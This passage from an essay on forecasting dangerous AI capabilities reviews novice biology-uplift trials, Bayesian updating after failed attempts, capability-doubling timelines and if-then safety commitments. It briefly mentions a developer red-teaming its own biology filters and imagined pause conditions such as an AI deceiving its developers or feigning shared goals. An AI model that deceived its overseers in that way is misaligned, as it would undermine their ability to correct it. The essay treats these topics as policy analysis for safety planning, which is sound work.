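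Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also write that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. They ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five who had an OpenAI model completed a three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to it about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The pilot therefore gives little reason to think that AI helps, and it didn't test whether skill or knowledge was the larger obstacle.

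In the study's early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The team switched to a text-based model, which seemed to fix the problem.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure reliably or recognize common faults, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They conclude that expert judgment is a real barrier, but basic laboratory skills are a much lower one than people assume.

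To show that ordinary people can learn these skills, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. Those graduates had teachers and several years, so this is weak evidence about someone working alone. The Active Site trial provides better evidence. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group did it with no mentor and no AI.

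Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which tries to reduce biological risks, so they have a professional reason to warn against complacency. But if they are right that judgment is the harder part, AI could matter a great deal, because a model can use words to help a novice work out what went wrong. That would require good advice, which the AI often didn't give in the trial.

### Where the novices went wrong

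Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on DNA assembly, where the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method of joining them. They could do this at a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

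The original coding counted a request for materials as right if it included the correct pieces, even when the participant had also asked for several wrong ones. Under this coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 then assembled the DNA correctly, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main problem. The notebooks showed what people used in their final attempt.

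| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the hands-on step | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people, not 56, reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the original coding. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The reanalysis shows how much such errors may have lowered the success rate.

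The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful in their lab work, and some of those with bad plans would have failed anyway. If the rate did apply to everyone, and all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the AI group. If instead the plans had stayed the same and nobody had made a hands-on mistake, 29 would have succeeded, or 38%. On these figures, bad plans and poor hands-on work were about equally serious, since fixing either one would have roughly doubled the number of successes.

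Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is strong evidence that the advice has improved. It doesn't show how many more novices would succeed, because a person might misread good advice, ignore it, or follow it and fail at the next step. Uplift also depends on how well the internet group performs. If people using only web search chose the wrong DNA as often as people using the 2025 models, those models were no worse than web search, and the better 2026 models could produce a clear advantage.

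### Whether people used AI badly

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, thinks trials like this may understate what AI can do in the real world, because many people are slow to learn how to use it well.

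The evidence is mixed on whether novices who use AI more do better in the laboratory. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who consulted the AI more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. The amount of use is also a poor test of whether AI helps, since someone may ask many questions either because the work is going well or because it has gone badly wrong.

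A study of biology tasks done entirely at a computer gives clearer evidence of novices using AI poorly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so novices must sometimes have rejected a right answer or failed to get one.

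The interval is far from the value that would mean no effect, unlike the interval from the laboratory trial, although both studies used models from about the same period. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found that people without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure as those who used the internet alone.

An AI model's high scores on test questions are weak evidence that it can help a beginner, even with the parts of laboratory work that need no manual skill. Choosing the DNA in the Active Site trial was a computer task, and nearly half of those who requested materials got it wrong. A test question states the problem and often lists the possible answers, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to realize that there is a problem, give the model the relevant information and notice if its answer doesn't fit.

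### What would settle the dispute

A repeat of the trial with current models would help most, provided that it separately recorded how many people started the hands-on work with a workable plan and how many of those succeeded. Suppose better advice raised the number with workable plans from 29 to 55. If 41% of them still succeeded, there would be about 23 successes instead of 12, and bad advice would have been a large part of the problem. If there were still only about 12, the extra people would have failed at the hands-on step, and better advice would have exposed manual skill as the bottleneck. The internet group's results would show how much of any improvement was due to AI.

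The repeat would also need more participants or easier tasks. With 6% of people finishing, another trial of the same size could easily miss a doubling again.

UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, from October 2026, describes a planned study that will test AI's advice separately from novices' laboratory skill. Researchers plan to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields, who will each write or troubleshoot laboratory instructions using either a leading AI model or web search. Professionals will then try to carry out the instructions with harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote them. If the AI group's instructions work no better, advice is still a bottleneck. If they work much better, AI has improved the plans, but the study won't show whether a novice could carry them out. To test that, researchers could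 give every novice the same expert-checked plan and let only half of them consult AI while they work.

Cheaper tests can track the quality of a model's advice between trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory results, including the unclear images and failed experiments that tests based on published figures may leave out. These tasks are closer to a beginner's problems than most biology questions are, but they test the model without a beginner using it.

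Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Righetti says four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. He wants trials about every six months, and he advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company, and he considers skilled staff harder to find than money. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work, so the best evidence on what AI can do for a novice in the laboratory was more than a year old.

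## How far a failure should move a forecast, and when to prepare

How much a disappointing result like the Active Site trial should lower a forecast depends on how likely that result was if the capability was only a few years away. If the result was likely even then, it should lower the forecast only slightly.

### Updating on one failure

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, makes this exact. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 40% chance is the same as odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. The rule is

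posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 40% chance of working within three years, and then somebody tries it and fails. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the capability won't work within three years, today's attempt was certain to fail. If it will, suppose today's attempt still had a 40% chance of failing. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, so the failure lowers the odds from 0.67 to 0.27, which is a probability of 21%.

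Now suppose the forecaster knows in advance that a complement is missing, so today's attempt is 95% likely to fail even if the capability is coming. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, and the estimate falls only to 39%. If the forecaster is only 50% sure that a complement is missing, the chance of failure is halfway between 40% and 95%, or 67.5%, and the estimate falls to 31%.

| What the forecaster thinks was missing | Chance of failing today if the capability is coming | Estimate after the failure |
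|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 40% | 21% |
| Perhaps a complement (even chance) | 67.5% | 31% |
| Definitely a complement | 95% | 39% |

Much of the disagreement between the timing view and the sceptical view is about the number in the middle column. Someone who thinks nearly every technology fails at first will put a high number there, so a failure will hardly change their forecast. A sceptic who thinks a good idea usually shows some early success will choose a low number and change their forecast a lot.

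The result also depends on the starting estimate, which has to be a judgment because nobody has published a revival rate. A forecaster who started at 20% would drop to 9% if no complement was known to be missing, or to 19% if one was definitely missing. A forecaster who started at 60% would drop to 38% or 59% in the same two cases.

A forecaster who blames a failure on a missing complement has to accept a much larger update if another attempt fails after the complement arrives. Suppose the new attempt would have only a 10% chance of failing if the capability is coming. If it fails, the estimate drops from 39% to 6%, and a forecaster who still says 39% is making excuses for the idea. To prevent this, forecasters should write down the chance of failure before the attempt.

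Clumsy testing, like a missing complement, makes failure likely even when the model has the ability. In a 2024 entry in its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. Still, a failure in such a test should move a forecast less than a failure after testers tried hard to make the model succeed.

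### Why three failures may count as one

If one failure lowers the estimate from 40% to 21%, further failures justify the same likelihood ratio only if each is independent evidence. In that case, three failures would multiply the original odds by 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, and leave an estimate of 4%.

This is right only if the attempts failed for unrelated reasons. If all three used the same AI model and it was too weak, the second and third were bound to fail once the first had, so their failures add no evidence and the estimate stays at 21%. In an intermediate case, where each later attempt has a 90% chance of failing after the earlier failures, the estimate would be 18%, much closer to 21% than to 4%.

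AI agents in 2023 came close to the extreme case. People saw Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and many imitations fail on thousands of tasks. Most of these programs ran on the same few OpenAI models, so the failures were strong evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about agents in general.

Leo Szilard made a related mistake when he gave up on the nuclear chain reaction after beryllium and indium had failed. Suppose that, if a chain reaction was possible, exactly one of the 92 elements would sustain it, and each was equally likely to be that element. Then even if Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, any two elements had a 98% chance (90 ÷ 92) of both failing. Two failures would lower a 10% estimate that it was possible to 9.8%. Szilard's failures should have lowered his estimate more than that, because he had picked elements that looked promising, but not nearly enough to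 justify withdrawing the patent.

### From a trend to a starting date

A probability helps a forecaster decide whether to prepare. To decide when, the forecaster needs a date, and a steady trend can supply one:

time until the capability arrives = doubling time × number of doublings needed.

Suppose an AI can reliably complete security tasks that take an expert 30 minutes, and the dangerous task takes eight hours. Going from 30 minutes to eight hours requires four doublings. That would take 32 months at the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, or about 19 months at its revised figure of 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, which gives about 23 months. Lyptus measured the task length at which models succeed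 half the time, while AISI used an 80% success rate, so the estimates are only roughly comparable.

The forecaster then subtracts the time it takes to build safeguards. Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how long that is. In September 2023 the company defined a set of stricter protections, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024 it published a plan for them and said its teams were already building them. It switched them on in May 2025, so the work probably took between seven months, counting from the plan, and 20 months, counting from the definition.

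| Doubling time | Sixteenfold growth takes | Latest start if safeguards take 7 months | Latest start if they take 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 months | In 25 months | In 12 months |
| 5.7 months | 23 months | In 16 months | In 3 months |
| 4.7 months | 19 months | In 12 months | About a month ago |

Between the top and bottom rows, a faster trend shortens the wait by 13 months, and the time left before work has to start shrinks by the same amount. Relying on an old measurement also reduces that time. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush them. That was a sensible trade, but if the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to 2.4 times its starting value in six months.

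The trend itself may also change. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Leaving out any single model kept its February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the arrival between 16 and 20 months away. This small range suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but it gives much less assurance about future models, since the next two beat the trend.

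The length of the dangerous task is also uncertain. If it takes 32 hours, AI needs two more doublings to reach it, which adds 16 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. It is safer to schedule the work from the earliest plausible date than from the middle one, because people can usually set aside safeguards they finish early but can't recover lost time.

### The case for preparing early

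Preparing for a capability that never arrives wastes some money and effort, but failing to prepare for one that does arrive may be far worse. Suppose safeguards would prevent harm worth 20 times their cost if the capability arrived. Building them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of its arriving is above one in 20, or 5%.

This makes the decision easier than the forecast, because all three estimates in the first table (21%, 31% and 39%) are well above 5%. The forecaster can recommend safeguards without settling what went wrong. Disagreement about the missing complement would not lead to the wrong decision, but counting one failure three times would, because the resulting estimate of 4% is below 5%. Isidor Rabi made the same point to Fermi about acting on an uncertain forecast.

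Real costs are harder to estimate than these, and safeguards rarely prevent all the harm. If they prevented half of it, the threshold would double to 10%. But the estimates would still have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial, distinguishes in his essay for METR between when a company should start developing safeguards and when those safeguards have to work reliably. Once a trial finds a real danger, the safeguards already need to work, so it is too late to start developing them. He adds that companies that deploy safeguards early can learn from attacks and customers' complaints. This should reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that the filters block, so part of the early effort is useful even if the danger is slow to arrive.

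### If-then commitments

People who disagree about whether a capability is coming can still agree on what to do if it comes. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on this idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready.

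Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In his example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer must then make sure that determined users cannot get such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

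If-then commitments are well suited to dismissed capabilities because people can agree to them without deciding whether today's failure is temporary. Someone who expects the capability soon gets protections soon, and a skeptic who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, expecting to pay for little beyond regular testing.

Testing for the tripwire directly is impractical because it would mean letting people build weapons. Developers therefore use substitutes, from laboratory trials with harmless organisms down to simple question sets. Most of these are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is close. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present.

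Anthropic has the longest experience with such a policy. In a February review, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its commitments had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biology questions, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company was assessing its own policy, but it also reported a serious failure. It had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a threshold. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The slower studies did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic switched on the protections despite this "zone of ambiguity", but found it hard to persuade others to act on such evidence.

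Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, because less careful companies might take the lead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have led to very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

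Critics saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the new policy, wrote that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses. The critics are right that a promise is weak protection against a company that can rewrite it. Such a promise can still be useful as a plan because it gives staff a target before the danger is obvious, as the biology filters show.

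The new policy also allows for forecasts. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research requires, among other conditions, that Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. The company had warned in an earlier filing that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards, and it admitted in a revised version that this had already happened.

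METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. No measurement of research speed is accurate enough to tell 1.97 from 2, which is a good reason for a buffer. The drawback of relying on expectations is that outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision.

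### The case against preparing early

Some of the effort will go to waste. Karnofsky himself warns that many of today's tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Staff who spend a year guarding against one danger also can't spend that year on another, which may turn out to be the real one.

Restrictions can also delay benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that companies should slow AI development rather than stop it. He considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in continuing, but the harm he describes is real, because a treatment that arrives a year late can't help the people who died in that year.

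A warning that turns out to be unnecessary can also make people ignore the next one. The usual example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full, citing the risk that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, headlines had described a model too dangerous to release, and some researchers had accused the company of seeking publicity.

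People dispute whether this was a false alarm. The full model did no obvious large-scale harm, and it was weak compared with models from a few years later. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and had not predicted a disaster, and the delay lasted only nine months. Its concern also fitted later models much better, as the AI slop sent to curl showed. OpenAI was probably too cautious about GPT-2 but right about where the technology was going.

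One unnecessary precaution is weak evidence of bad judgment. If people take precautions against dangers that each have a 5% chance of arriving, about 19 out of 20 precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, even if every decision was correct. The public may still see those precautions as mistakes and stop listening before a real danger arrives. People who give warnings can reduce this risk by stating the probability and what evidence would make them withdraw the warning.

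### Cheap preparation and costly restriction

Most of these objections apply to restrictions more than to preparation. A company can test its models, design filters and train staff without withholding anything from its customers. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February the company set a goal of finding ways around its own biology filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by the target date of January 1, 2027, but it finished on October 6. If no one ever tries to misuse its models for biology, Anthropic will have lost some researchers' time.

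Withholding a model has much greater drawbacks. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by November 30 so that its safety measures could catch up. This pause is narrower than the pause in development that Amodei opposes, but customers still have to wait for better models, and the company gives up revenue.

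Costly measures need better evidence. Suppose a company must decide whether to publish a model's weights, and forecasters estimate the chance that better scaffolds will make the model dangerous within three years. If withholding the weights costs six units and would prevent the same 20 units of harm, the threshold is 30%. The forecaster at 39% would withhold the weights, and the one at 21% would publish them. An estimate of 31% is too close to the threshold to settle the decision. The diagnosis of the failure therefore matters a great deal here, unlike with cheap safeguards.

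It also matters whether the developer can reverse its decision. Righetti's proposal to run laboratory trials about twice a year assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. A developer can do this while it runs the model only on its own computers, but not after publishing the weights, because anyone can then keep a copy and remove the protections. A model's present failure is therefore a better reason to release it under the developer's control than to publish its weights.

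### A procedure for retesting

A forecaster who sees a dangerous capability fail can begin by naming the bottleneck specifically enough that someone could later find the explanation wrong, as with "The model loses track of its work after 8,000 tokens" rather than "The technology isn't ready." If several explanations seem plausible, the forecaster should write down each one with a probability.

The next step is to find a measure of the bottleneck and use its trend to calculate when the measure will reach the necessary level. If no measure exists, creating one may be the most useful preparation, as METR's time horizons were for agents.

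The forecaster then sets a date for retesting and lists events that would bring it forward. The date should leave enough time to build safeguards if the result is bad, and it should come within about one doubling time of the bottleneck. The events might include a new model, a large fall in price, a better scaffold or a specialist's first success. Cheap tests can run often, and an expensive trial can follow whenever their results change sharply. Repeating a test on the same model with the same scaffold adds little, for the same reason that three failures may count as one. Ideally, the person judging the result should not be someone who would lose out from a restriction.

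Finally, the forecaster records what would count as a real limit. This might be a physical argument like the one against the rocket pack, a repeated failure after the missing part has arrived, or a measure that stops improving even as developers spend more. If such a limit appears, the forecaster can test less often, and the growing intervals in *Timing Technology* become reasonable.

Writing this down in advance makes it harder to change the standard later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, imagines the conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers or pretends to share their goals. It argues that AI has since met or nearly met them all, so companies should pause. But these conditions are a guess made after the events. Someone else could as easily imagine conditions that AI has not met, and only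 a record from 2020 could settle what people would have accepted then.

For Auto-GPT, such a record might have looked like this:

| Entry | What a forecaster could have written in April 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | The model makes too many mistakes and forgets what it has done | Both improved, and agents became useful |
| Trend | The longest task an agent finishes half the time (no figures yet) | METR published figures in 2025, going back to 2019 |
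| Retest | When a clearly better model appears, or in six months | A test that November still used GPT-4, so its poor results added little |
| Real limit | Two new generations of models with no increase in task length | Task length rose many times over |

This is easier to write in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, when a forecaster might have blamed the scaffold and tracked the wrong thing for a year. The entry for a real limit would have helped even then, because if agents were completing longer tasks, the forecaster would have known they were improving, whatever the cause.
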